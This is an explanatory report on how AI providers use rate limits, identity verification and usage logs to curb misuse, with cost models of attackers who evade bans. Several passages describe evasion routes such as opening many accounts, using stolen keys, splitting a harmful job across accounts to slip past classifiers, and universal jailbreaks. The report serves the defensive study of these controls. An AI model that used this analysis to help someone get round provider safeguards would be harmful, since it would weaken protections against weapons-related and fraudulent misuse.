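# Per-user limits, identity checks and usage records as controls on AI misuse

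## What quotas, identity checks and usage records are meant to do

Most people who use an advanced AI model don't have a copy of it. They send requests over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on computers controlled by its developer or a cloud company. Because every request passes through the company's machines, the company can cap how much each customer uses, ask some customers to prove who they are, and keep a record of what each one did. It can't do any of this for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware.

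The caps began largely as commercial tools. *Rate limits*, a guide for programmers from ChatGPT maker OpenAI, gives three reasons for them: protecting against abuse, giving all customers fair access, and controlling the load on the servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service to overload it, an attack on the service that has little to do with harm done through a model's answers. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the equivalent guide from the maker of Claude, mentions both misuse and capacity in its first sentence, and later mentions customers who overspend by accident. Whether such tools can also hold back people who want to do harm with a model depends a good deal on how the tools work.

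### How a request reaches the model

A customer first opens an account, then logs in to chat in a browser. A programmer can also create a key to use the API, the interface that lets one piece of software call another. The key is a long secret string that the program sends with every request. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each key belongs to an "organization" (in effect, a customer account), and OpenAI counts each request as that organization's use.

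Next the server compares the request with the organization's remaining allowance. If the request fits, the model runs and the server returns the answer, along with a unique request number and the allowance that remains. Otherwise the server returns error 429.

Finally, the company adds the request to its usage record. A sample entry in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* covers about six and a half hours of one day in January 2025. It lists 470 requests, 141,201 tokens in and 9,756 tokens out (tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that the models read and write). That averages about 300 tokens in and 21 out per request, so the requests probably came from a program doing a short, repetitive job. The entry doesn't show what the job was. OpenAI can also break such totals down by key. The text of requests and answers, if a company stores it, is a separate record that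 reveals much more.

### How a quota works

Anthropic enforces its limits with a method called a token bucket. The tokens here are permits, not the chunks of text mentioned above. For example, a bucket might hold 10 permits and gain one a minute, with each request using one.

A customer who has been idle starts with a full bucket and can send ten requests in the same second, the largest burst the bucket's size allows. The server refuses the eleventh. A minute later one more request gets through, and after that the customer gets one answer a minute, however fast the program sends requests. If the customer stops, the bucket refills in ten minutes and then stays at ten. So in any stretch of *t* minutes the customer can get at most 10 + *t* answers. That comes to 70 in an hour and 1,450 in a day, so the long-run total depends almost entirely on the refill rate.

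Real services run several such limits at once. Anthropic counts requests, input tokens and output tokens separately, and a customer has to stop at whichever limit they reach first. OpenAI counts failed requests against the per-minute limit, unlike the textbook version, so a program that keeps retrying makes its own wait longer. A monthly spending cap is also a quota, but over a longer period. A customer who reaches Anthropic's cap has to wait until the first day of the next month or ask for a higher limit.

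### Three levers, four effects

The identity check is the second of the three controls, after the quota, and it can be weak or strong. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises companies that build products on its models to make users register and log in, perhaps through an existing Gmail or LinkedIn account, and adds that requiring a credit card or ID card reduces risk further. OpenAI calls all of this "know your customer" (KYC), a term from banking. But a Gmail login shows only that somebody controls a Gmail address, while an ID check ties the account to a legal name, and a bank would recognise only the ID check as KYC.

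Usage records are the third control. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies twenty ways of governing AI models while they are in use, and treats usage accounting, account identity and rate limits as three separate mechanisms. Major providers already run the technical basis for all three. Ansari describes an authenticated account as less than full know-your-customer (KYC) verification.

Quotas, identity checks and usage records could reduce misuse by slowing it, deterring it, revealing patterns that no single request shows, or making it easier to trace the user afterwards. Each effect needs a different combination of these controls.

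Slowing misuse requires a quota, but a quota on each account doesn't limit a person who can open many accounts. In the example above, a person with twenty accounts can collect 29,000 answers in a day instead of 1,450 without exceeding the cap on any of them. Only an identity check, or some other way of making accounts scarce, can support the assumption that each person has one account.

Safeguards can deter misuse by making people expect it to take too much effort or by making them afraid of getting caught. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) relies on effort. It treats safeguards as barriers that take time to get past, and considers how many would-be attackers would still think the attempt worthwhile. In this scheme, an identity check matters mainly after a ban, because it makes coming back with a new account slow and likely to raise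 suspicion.

The best evidence on fear of getting caught comes from criminology. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the research agency of the US Department of Justice, the chance of being caught deters crime far better than even very harsh punishment. The criminologist Daniel Nagin argues more specifically in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension matters more than the severity of what follows. That is mildly encouraging for AI companies, whose worst penalty is usually to close an account. But the research is about crimes that police deal with, and NIJ stresses that police deter by making offenders *believe* that they will be caught, for instance by standing where offenders can see them. Users can't see a usage record, and a user who doesn't know that it exists, or who assumes that nobody reads it, has no reason to hold back. So this kind of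 deterrence needs a record, an identity check strong enough to make the user feel exposed, and some public sign that the company acts on what it finds.

Older work on crime prevention also separates effort from risk. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* lists controlling access to facilities and tools under "increase the effort", and reducing anonymity, as with ID cards for taxi drivers, under "increase the risks". An identity check for an AI service plausibly makes misuse both harder and riskier for the user.

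The third effect, revealing patterns, requires usage records and linkage, which is the ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to the same person or group. Many companies screen requests with a classifier, a second model that judges whether a text is harmful. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that people can get around classifiers built by prompting a language model by splitting a harmful job into harmless-looking steps or spreading it across accounts. Stored logs let a company later find what the live screening missed. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defence that follows each user's history, and states that it assumes a stable identifier, such as an account, across sessions.

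How much the record must contain depends on the pattern it is meant to reveal. Request counts alone can reveal an account that sends requests day and night at the maximum rate. But a person or a program has to read the questions to notice that forty harmless ones add up to one dangerous project. A quota can help a little here by flagging accounts to check. OpenAI suggests that developers either stop users who exceed a limit or send them to a person for review.

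Tracing begins after harm has occurred or is suspected. It relies on usage records and identity checks, and quotas don't help with it. Records link an incident to an account, but linking the account to a person takes an identity check or other evidence, such as a payment card. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the hypothetical developer has a person review the worst incidents and report the user to the authorities. That report achieves little if the account is under a made-up name.

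### Misuse that needs many requests and misuse that needs few

Some misuse only works in bulk. Distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers, may take a very large number of them. A fraud operation that writes a personal message to each target needs at least one answer per target. Getting a million answers through the small bucket above would take about 694 days, while a thousand such buckets would take sixteen and a half hours. Real allowances for paying programmers run to thousands of requests a minute, so the actual delay is far shorter, but a quota still means that anyone who wants many answers must either wait or get more accounts.

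Other misuse may need only a single answer, such as the missing step in making a weapon. A quota does essentially nothing to prevent this, because a usable service must allow each user at least one request. An identity check may still deter the person, and a record may still help an investigator, but it will contain one odd request among a great many ordinary ones. The harms that most concern the Frontier Model Forum, which include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, tend to be of this kind. OpenAI recommends limits on individual users to counter high-volume misuse.

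The number of requests a misuse takes depends on the other safeguards. If the model refuses a dangerous question, the user has to hunt for a wording that works, and every failed attempt counts against their quota and may leave a flagged entry in the record. Clymer and colleagues build on this with an example in which repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. Good refusals can therefore turn a misuse that takes one request into one that takes many, which quotas can limit and records can reveal. But once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, a method of rewriting any forbidden question so that the model answers it, the next user may again need only one request.

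### An account is not a person

The main API limits are not per-user. OpenAI sets them at the level of an organization or a project within it, "not user level", and Anthropic also sets them for organizations. An account may not correspond to one person, for several reasons.

One person can hold many accounts. A ban then closes one of them, and a quota caps each without capping the total. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* concedes the point and replies that new accounts, payment methods and verifications all cost something, so providers may want to make disposable identities harder to get. How much they cost matters enormously, and people with more resources can presumably afford more of them. Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty mechanisms as adequate against a hostile user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and only three against a user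 with the resources of a state. (Those counts include output filters and much else besides the three levers, and they are largely one researcher's judgement: a second rater checked the readiness scores of seven mechanisms.)

Many people can also share one account. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a financial-services company that uses a gateway server to pass requests from its staff to several AI providers. Employees identify themselves to the gateway with an internal credential. The gateway then calls the provider with a different credential, which the employees never see, and records which person or application made the request. The company can trace a request to an employee, but the provider may well be able to trace it only to the company. If one employee misbehaves, a provider that can identify only the account has to cut off everyone who uses it or no one.

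Products built on a hosted model have the same problem, except that their users are strangers rather than employees. OpenAI partly addresses it with the safety identifier, a code that the product's developer attaches to each request to mark which end user sent it. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but does not require them. To keep users' identities private, it advises developers to scramble the username or email address before using it as the code. OpenAI can then see that two requests to a product came from the same user, but it needs the developer's help to identify that user.

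The person using an account may not be its owner. A thief with a stolen key uses up the owner's quota, and the usage record points to the owner. A quota can still limit the damage, even if nobody knows who the thief is. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for how AI agents get access to other software, requires a limit on each combination of key and network address, partly so that a stolen key can't be used to extract data quickly.

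### Why pseudoephedrine and banking are useful comparisons

Two older systems also combine per-person thresholds, identity checks and central records. US rules on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that illegal laboratories can turn into methamphetamine, cap how much each person may buy, require buyers to show identification, and have sellers record the sales, in many states in a shared database. Banks must check who their customers are, report cash transactions above a set amount, and send the government a report when a transaction looks criminal. People try to evade both systems by splitting a large purchase or payment into small ones or sending others in their place. The comparison with AI is imperfect because pills and cash deposits are easier to count and classify than questions to a model. But researchers have studied both systems for years, so there is evidence on how people respond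 to the rules and how the rules burden everyone else.

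## The limits and identity checks AI companies apply in 2026

### What the usage tiers allow

OpenAI and Anthropic sort their API customers into tiers, each with its own quotas. The table shows each company's currently published tiers. The last column is for OpenAI's Astra model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Company and tier | How a customer gets in | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute |
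|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Free | Be in a supported country | $100 | Not listed |
| OpenAI Build | Buy $5 of credit in total | $500 | 5,000 |
| OpenAI Launch | Buy $100 in total | $5,000 | 10,000 |
| OpenAI Grow | Buy $500 in total | $200,000 | 15,000 |
| Anthropic Evaluation | Possible starting point for new accounts | Not listed | Below Start |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 | 4,000 |
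| Anthropic Build | The same | $1,000 | 10,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | The same | $200,000 | 13,000 |
| Anthropic Custom | Arrange it with the sales team | None | By agreement |

OpenAI automatically moves an organisation to a higher tier once its total purchases reach a threshold, and $500 of credit is enough for the top tier. The threshold sorts customers by how much they want to buy, which indicates almost nothing about what they want to do.

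OpenAI used to require a waiting period as well as payments before it raised an account's usage limits. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on the company's developer forum, quotes an older scheme in which the top tier required $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days since the first payment, and the second paid tier required a week. The current tiers have no listed waiting period. This helps honest startups that need high limits quickly, but a new account can presumably reach high limits on its first day, which makes a banned account easier to replace.

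Anthropic appears to tie its limits less closely to payment. In *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, the company tells customers that no deposit or purchase will move them to a higher tier. It assigns tiers itself, and customers who already use at least half of their allowance can ask for more. An earlier help page promised the second tier to anyone who had bought $40 of credit. Payment still matters because API use costs money, so a usage history is mostly a payment history. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud also move up as they build a record of paid invoices.

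Anthropic's Evaluation tier comes closest to a safety measure. Anthropic may start new customers on this tier, with lower limits than the published ones, and describes this as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. The limits rise automatically as the account builds a history, so somebody who opens a new account after every ban would keep returning to the lowest limits. OpenAI's waiting periods must once have had the same effect.

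For a customer who wants a lot of answers, the monthly cap matters more than the rate limit. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The Start tier allows 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens per minute. A customer who used all of that would spend $8 a minute and reach the $500 cap in about an hour.

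If a customer asks ordinary questions, each with 300 input tokens and 700 output tokens, one answer costs about three cents. The Start tier's $500 buys roughly 16,000 answers, and the Scale tier's $200,000 buys about 6.6 million. A single Start account would therefore be a slow way to collect answers for a large distillation project, but it would be ample for somebody who needs a few hundred answers about a weapon.

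The limits also change quickly. When Ansari saved the companies' documentation in May 2026, Anthropic's lowest listed tier allowed 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens per minute. The Start tier now allows 80 times as many requests. Part of the increase may reflect renamed tiers, since the newest customers may now begin in the Evaluation tier. Still, a limit based on how much misuse Anthropic could tolerate probably wouldn't rise this much in about half a year, so growing capacity seems a likelier explanation.

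### Checking who the customer is

Some OpenAI models have access requirements besides a payment threshold. The best-known is organisation verification, which OpenAI introduced in April 2025. Once someone at the customer organisation has verified their identity with a government-issued ID, the organisation becomes eligible for OpenAI's more advanced models. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its usage policies.

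At its launch, the scheme let one ID verify only one organisation every 90 days, or about four a year. Much of the scheme's effect depends on this rule, because without it one person with one passport could verify twenty organisations in an afternoon and collect twenty allowances.

Anthropic's checks apply to individual Claude users too. The company's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three occasions for a check: when a user tries to reach certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", and as part of other safety or compliance measures. These categories are too broad for a user to work out what would trigger a check. Anthropic may have kept them vague deliberately, because a precise list would help people who want to avoid the triggers.

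The user needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, photocopies or digital IDs. The user may also have to take a live selfie, which presumably makes it harder to use someone else's document. The check usually takes less than five minutes. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can look at them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal.

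Anthropic doesn't state whether a person can verify several accounts with the same identity document. If they can, the check ties each account to a name but doesn't limit how many accounts one person can have. Anthropic could still link those accounts and ban them together if it compares the documents used to verify them.

Most quotas don't depend on identity checks. Anthropic says it is rolling out the checks for "a few use cases", and a customer can reach OpenAI's published rate limits by buying credit. The companies therefore apply quotas to everyone but strong identity checks to only some people.

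### Blocking one user of someone else's product

OpenAI's safety identifiers are codes that mark which of a product's users sent each request. They also let OpenAI block one user without cutting off the whole product.

OpenAI's process for GPT-5 starts with a classifier that sorts requests by risk. According to OpenAI, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

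With identifiers, OpenAI can act against one user instead. It may first hold back an answer while it runs further checks. If it is highly confident that the user has broken the rules, it blocks the identifier, and all later requests that use it fail. OpenAI currently can't unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct. It focuses this enforcement on risky biology and chemistry.

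The arrangement depends heavily on the product's developer. A blocked user who opens a new account with the product gets a new code. OpenAI asks developers to prevent this, so a small app with an email sign-up has to solve the multiple-account problem for OpenAI. A developer who wanted to misuse the model could also attach a new code to every request, but the organisation-level warnings would still count against that developer because all the requests come through one customer account.

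Developers have a reason to send identifiers even if OpenAI doesn't require them, because a developer who sends none risks losing access for every user over the misuse of a few.

### Different models for vetted users

AI companies can also use identity checks to decide what a customer may ask a model. In November 2026, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

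When Fable's safeguards flag a question, most Claude apps send it to a less capable model, using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Unvetted customers seem to lose little on other subjects. Anthropic reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one test of scientific research by AI agents.

Unlike a quota, an access programme can prevent misuse that takes only one request, because it can withhold the dangerous answer from unvetted users. But it works only as well as the safeguards on the public version. Somebody who gets a dangerous question past Fable's classifiers reaches the same underlying model that Anthropic's vetted users get.

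*Cyber Verification Program*, a help page from October 2026, describes how Anthropic vets security professionals. The program has three levels of access: Defense, Red Team (the usual name for people who attack a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses) and Specialized Access. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. Individuals can get only Defense Access, and they need a paid plan. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organisation in depth together with the US government.

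An ID card can't show what somebody intends to do. Anthropic also judges the risk of giving an organisation access. It considers whether the organisation's work is mainly defensive, whether somebody could divert its access, and whether a government could compel it to hand that access over. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

The programme also addresses two weaknesses of ordinary accounts, one of which is that API keys can be stolen. Customers with Defense Access have until December 15, 2026 to stop using API keys and adopt a phishing-resistant login method. Until then, their keys expire after seven days, so a thief can use one for a week at most.

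The other weakness is that many people may use one account. An organisation approved to use Mythos needs separate permission to serve customers with it. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which the organisation's own staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. It isn't yet reviewing applications for products that customers operate themselves. Without this restriction, one approved company could pass Mythos on to thousands of people Anthropic had never vetted.

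Anthropic requires approved customers to let it retain usage records so that it can watch for misuse, with some exemptions. By default, people review the requests that automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that human review, so Anthropic limits the programme there to customers who already have an exemption.

OpenAI has a special access programme for the life sciences, for customers whose beneficial work requires a less restricted version of its services.

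### What governments require

The companies designed these measures themselves, and the law has so far focused on other parts of the industry. Ansari compares the EU AI Act, a US executive order from 2023 and the UK's emerging code for frontier AI. All three set thresholds by the amount of computing used to train a model, and none of those thresholds creates obligations for running one.

The proposal to apply banking's know-your-customer (KYC) checks to AI also began with training. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued that the US government should require these checks of companies that rent out computing power. The requirement would apply only above a threshold set to capture the development of the most advanced models. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Egan and Heim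 saw an advantage over export controls on chips, because a provider can adjust or cut off a customer's computing at any time, whereas a seller can't take back a chip.

The idea doesn't apply as well to people who only use a model. Ansari points out that customers who train models tend to be large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, while a hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, often from programs. A cloud company can investigate a customer who wants to rent thousands of chips for months, but investigating everyone who spends $5 on credit would be much harder.

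In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it.

A different US rule, in force since November 19, 2026, requires a licence for advanced AI chips if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. A data centre can hardly comply without knowing who its large customers are, so the rule probably requires some identity checks in practice. Like Egan and Heim's proposal, it concerns customers who rent computing power, and it doesn't require OpenAI or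 Anthropic to check the identity of people who send questions to their models.

Official guidance comes closer to the measures in this section. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help companies comply with the AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, the code lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. A programme like Anthropic's could therefore count towards a company's commitments, but a company could also choose other measures. Voluntary guidance on managing misuse from the US standards agency NIST, released as a second draft in January 2025, also treats limits on access as one possible safeguard.

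### How strong the controls are against different users

Ansari rates usage accounting, rate limiting and account identity as deployable now, and separately rates how well each would hold up against a hostile user:

| Control | User with few resources | User with moderate resources | User with a state's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage accounting | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Rate limiting | Adequate | Partial | Partial |
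| Account identity | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |

The pattern is plausible. A provider can count requests correctly whoever sends them, so the totals include a spy's usage but don't show that the customer is a spy. Rate limits still delay a well-funded user somewhat, because that user has to get more accounts. Identity checks fail most completely, because a government can issue genuine passports to people who don't exist, and a document check would accept them.

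But these ratings are Ansari's judgements and weren't tested against real or simulated attackers. Some are hard to explain. Ansari also considers a hostile *deployer*, the party that runs the model for others, and rates usage accounting as inadequate against a deployer with few resources but partial against one with moderate resources, even though a stronger opponent should not be easier to handle.

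A second rater checked Ansari's readiness scores for seven mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was 0.74 when Ansari gave partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven mechanisms, either figure could easily have been quite different. The second rater didn't check the ratings in the table, which are Ansari's alone.

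## How limits and bans change an attacker's costs

Ratings like Ansari's don't show clearly how much trouble a ban or quota would cause an attacker. A simple mathematical model with invented numbers gives a better idea. Suppose an attacker needs *N* answers from a hosted model. After each answer, the company notices and bans the account with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. A new account costs *c*, including anything the attacker needs to get it verified.

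### If the attacker can replace the account

The attacker starts with one account. Each of the first *N* − 1 answers has a probability *p* of triggering a ban that forces the attacker to replace the account. A ban triggered by the last answer requires no replacement, because the attacker already has all *N* answers. The attacker therefore uses 1 + (*N* − 1)*p* accounts on average.

With *N* = 200 and *p* = 0.05, an attacker would need about 11 accounts. These would cost about $11 at $1 each, or about $1,100 at $100 each. The number of accounts varies by chance, but most attackers would need between 5 and 17.

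At $1 each, the 11 accounts add about 5.5 cents to the cost of each answer. An ordinary answer from Claude Fable 5.2 already costs about 3 cents, so the price nearly triples, but all 200 answers still cost only about $17. At $100 each, the accounts add about $5.50 per answer, which would make many kinds of fraud unprofitable but probably wouldn't stop someone who badly wants those 200 answers.

### If the ban binds the person

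Now suppose the attacker can't get another account. To finish, they have to get through the first *N* − 1 answers without a ban, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). That is about 0.004%, or one in 27,000, for 200 answers and 81% for five.

The table shows both versions of the model with *p* = 0.05.

| Answers needed | Average accounts, if replaceable | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $100 each | Chance of finishing, if the ban binds the person |
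|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $1 | $100 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.2 | $1.20 | $120 | 81% |
| 20 | 1.95 | $1.95 | $195 | 38% |
| 200 | 10.95 | $10.95 | $1,095 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 501 | $501 | $50,095 | Practically zero |

For an attacker who needs 200 answers, the same detection system is close to a complete barrier if a ban binds the person, but only a minor expense if it doesn't. Even a ban that binds the person does little to stop someone who needs five answers. To cut that person's chance of finishing to 10%, the company would have to catch 44% of individual harmful answers.

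A company could ban people on weaker evidence, but the risk of a wrongful ban adds up over an innocent customer's many requests. If the company wrongly bans someone after one harmless request in 100,000, a customer who sends 10,000 requests a year has almost a one in ten chance of losing their account that year.

A ban that applies to a person doesn't stop that person's friends from using the service. By the same formula as before, a group that passes the job on each time someone is banned needs about 11 people on average to get 200 answers. In effect, *c* is now the cost of recruiting another person, which is probably much higher than the cost of another email address. Each recruit might also tell someone about the plan.

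### What a quota adds

An attacker who needs *N* answers and runs *k* accounts at once, each limited to *q* answers a day, will take *N*/(*qk*) days. With a limit of 10 answers a day per account, 200 answers take 20 days on one account and two days on ten.

The attacker has to pay for the extra speed. Running ten accounts at once means starting with ten and buying roughly ten replacements, so about 20 in total instead of 11. At $100 per account, the attacker spends about $900 more to save 18 days. At $1 per account, the difference is about $9, so the quota adds very little to the attacker's costs.

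The delay in replacing a banned account can matter more than the quota. If each replacement takes a week to become usable, ten bans add ten weeks to a job run on one account at a time. An attacker who plans ahead can avoid this delay by preparing spare accounts, unless the company also makes it hard to hold several at once.

### Where the assumptions fail

The weakest assumption is that each answer carries an independent risk of detection. Suppose half of all attackers have a way of asking that the company never detects, while the other half are detected on 10% of answers. The average detection rate is still 5%, so the average number of accounts needed is still about 11. But if bans bind the person, the chance of getting all 200 answers rises from 0.004% to about 50%, because everyone in the first half finishes. To judge how well binding bans work, the company therefore needs to know whether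 some methods always evade detection, as well as the average detection rate.

Correlation can also hurt the attacker. If ten accounts share a payment card and the company closes all ten whenever it catches one, the attacker loses ten accounts with each ban. The 200-answer job then uses about 110 accounts, worth $11,000 at $100 each. The company gets this large benefit from linking accounts without needing to know anybody's name.

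Attackers also learn from bans. If each ban lets an attacker halve the detection rate, getting the 200 answers takes about four accounts instead of 11. The company can also retrain its classifiers on the attempts it catches, which raises *p* over time for everyone who uses the same trick.

The cost model also fails for shared accounts, because an attacker who uses a stolen key or an employer's account pays little or nothing for it. Other users' ordinary requests may hide the harmful ones too.

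### A model that counts time

Clymer and colleagues work out a fuller model in which time is the main thing an attacker has to spend. The model is part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Their hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant with safeguards adds less than a set amount of risk. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

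The developer begins by paying a red team of testers to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what an attacker would need to know. The testers try to get answers, in any order and with any wording, and can use the internet, black markets and a cash budget. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). For each tester, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent evading safeguards.

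Bans would interfere with this main evaluation, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. So the system lets testers continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score.

The developer estimates the size of the penalty in a separate ban evaluation. A second red team tries to get past the identity check and open new accounts, and the developer measures how long that takes. Testers can't do everything a criminal might, such as using a stolen identity, so experts adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods. The developer needs to run this evaluation only once for a given set of checks.

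Next comes the *time-cost curve*, which gives an attacker's chance of success after any amount of time invested. The developer estimates one curve for a world without the assistant and another for an assistant without safeguards. Safeguards then stretch the second curve. If an attacker would make *Q* requests a day without safeguards, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the attacker needs *E*(*r*) extra days to reach the same point:

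*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p*_pre and *p*_post are the chances of success before and after the developer adds safeguards. For example, if a project needs 200 requests over 60 days, and the attacker is banned ten times and takes three days to regain access each time, the bans add 30 days. The attacker then has the same chance of success after 90 days as they would have had after 60 without the bans.

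Whether 30 days matters depends on how patient attackers are. Clymer and colleagues describe this with a *willingness-to-pay distribution*, which gives the share of attackers who would invest each amount of time before giving up. The expected annual harm is then

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, and *f* is the willingness-to-pay distribution. The integral is the chance of success averaged over patient and impatient attackers. The developer calculates this for the safeguarded assistant, subtracts the risk in a world without the assistant, and compares the difference with the limit it has set. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the curve for the assistant without safeguards, which looks like a slip.)

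In an invented example, ten people a year attempt a harmful project, and anyone who completes it has a one in ten chance of causing the harm. Four of the ten would keep going for at least 60 days, two of those four for at least 90, and one for 180. Without AI, the project takes 180 days and the expected number of successes per year is 0.1. An unprotected assistant shortens the project to 60 days and raises that number to 0.4, while a protected one shortens it to 90 days and raises the number to 0.2. The safeguards therefore cut the risk that the assistant adds from 0.3 to 0.1. But if all four people who would spend 60 days would also spend 90, the safeguards would not reduce the risk.

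Clymer and colleagues' inputs are hypothetical too. They describe a procedure but didn't run a red team or measure how long a banned user takes to return. The number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience would come from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call the result a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Attackers' patience seems especially hard to estimate, since very few people try to cause mass harm and experts can hardly survey them.

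The model also simplifies by assuming that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. It treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a very helpful assistant might lead more people to try. The authors acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values.

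The model can be used to estimate how quickly a developer has to react when safeguards fail. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards fail completely. The risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers still need time to finish their projects. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it has time to fix the safeguards or restrict access. The three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings. Clymer and colleagues note that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do large-scale harm in a few days, and that this kind of safety case is hard to make where a few requests are enough. The five-answer attacker in the simpler model is a problem for the same reason.

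### Fear of getting caught

Both models so far include the attacker's loss of money or time but not the risk of arrest. *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, adds the risk of punishment. In Becker's model, a person commits a crime if the expected benefit exceeds what they could gain by using their time and resources in other ways. The expected benefit depends on the chance and size of the punishment.

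A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing $2,000 both cost $1,000 on average, so they are equally bad for someone who cares only about the average outcome. If offenders thought this way, a government could save money on police by catching few people and punishing them harshly.

*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013), the basis for the National Institute of Justice's summary, suggests that the certainty of a penalty generally deters people more than its severity. A 50% chance of losing $2,000 should therefore deter more people than a smaller chance of a larger loss with the same expected value.

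Small chances of detection add up over many requests, which seems at first to favour AI companies. If each answer carries a 5% chance of a ban, someone who collects 200 answers is almost certain to be banned at least once, while someone who needs five has a 23% chance. An attacker should therefore expect to get caught on any large job.

But Nagin's conclusion is about catching a person. If the company bans a $1 account opened under a false name, it has caught nobody, and the attacker loses only a dollar. Even the certainty of such a ban shouldn't deter anyone, so a high detection rate can deter people only if the company also uses an identity check that is hard to fake.

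### The attacker's next best option

However expensive a company makes its accounts, an attacker won't pay more for them than the best alternative would cost, allowing for any difference in quality. The alternative might be another company with weaker checks, a human expert or an open-weight model.

Suppose our 200-answer attacker could rent a computer and do the same job with an open-weight model for $300. If the two models are equally useful, the attacker switches once accounts cost more than about $27 each, because the 11 accounts needed would then cost more than $300. Raising the price of an account from $27 to $1,000 doesn't prevent any more harm by this person. The company would see the misuse of its own model stop, and might easily mistake this for success, while the harm continued elsewhere.

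If the attacker thinks the hosted model's better answers are worth an extra $2,000, they will pay up to about $210 per account. So strong controls are most valuable when the hosted model can do something dangerous that the alternatives can't. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so a hosted model's advantage in any particular capability is likely to be temporary, and a patient attacker can wait for open-weight models to catch up. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, a better open-weight model raises the chance of success without the assistant, which reduces both the extra risk from the assistant and the benefit of its safeguards.

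A few months can still help a lot if defenders use them, for example to repair software before everyone has a model that can find its flaws. Attackers also may not all switch to open-weight models, because running a large one takes hardware and some skill. A novice who gets banned may give up instead of learning how.

Distillation is a partial exception, because someone who wants to copy the abilities of the best hosted model gains much less from the answers of a weaker open-weight one. Their main alternative is another leading company's model, so similarly strong controls at those companies would help a good deal.

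### What a cap leaves untouched

A quota directly removes only the use above it. A recent example is the quota at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced that from October 1, 2026, each person could submit at most two new papers a month and have no more than three active submissions at a time. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, partly because AI makes papers easier to produce. In September 2026, arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

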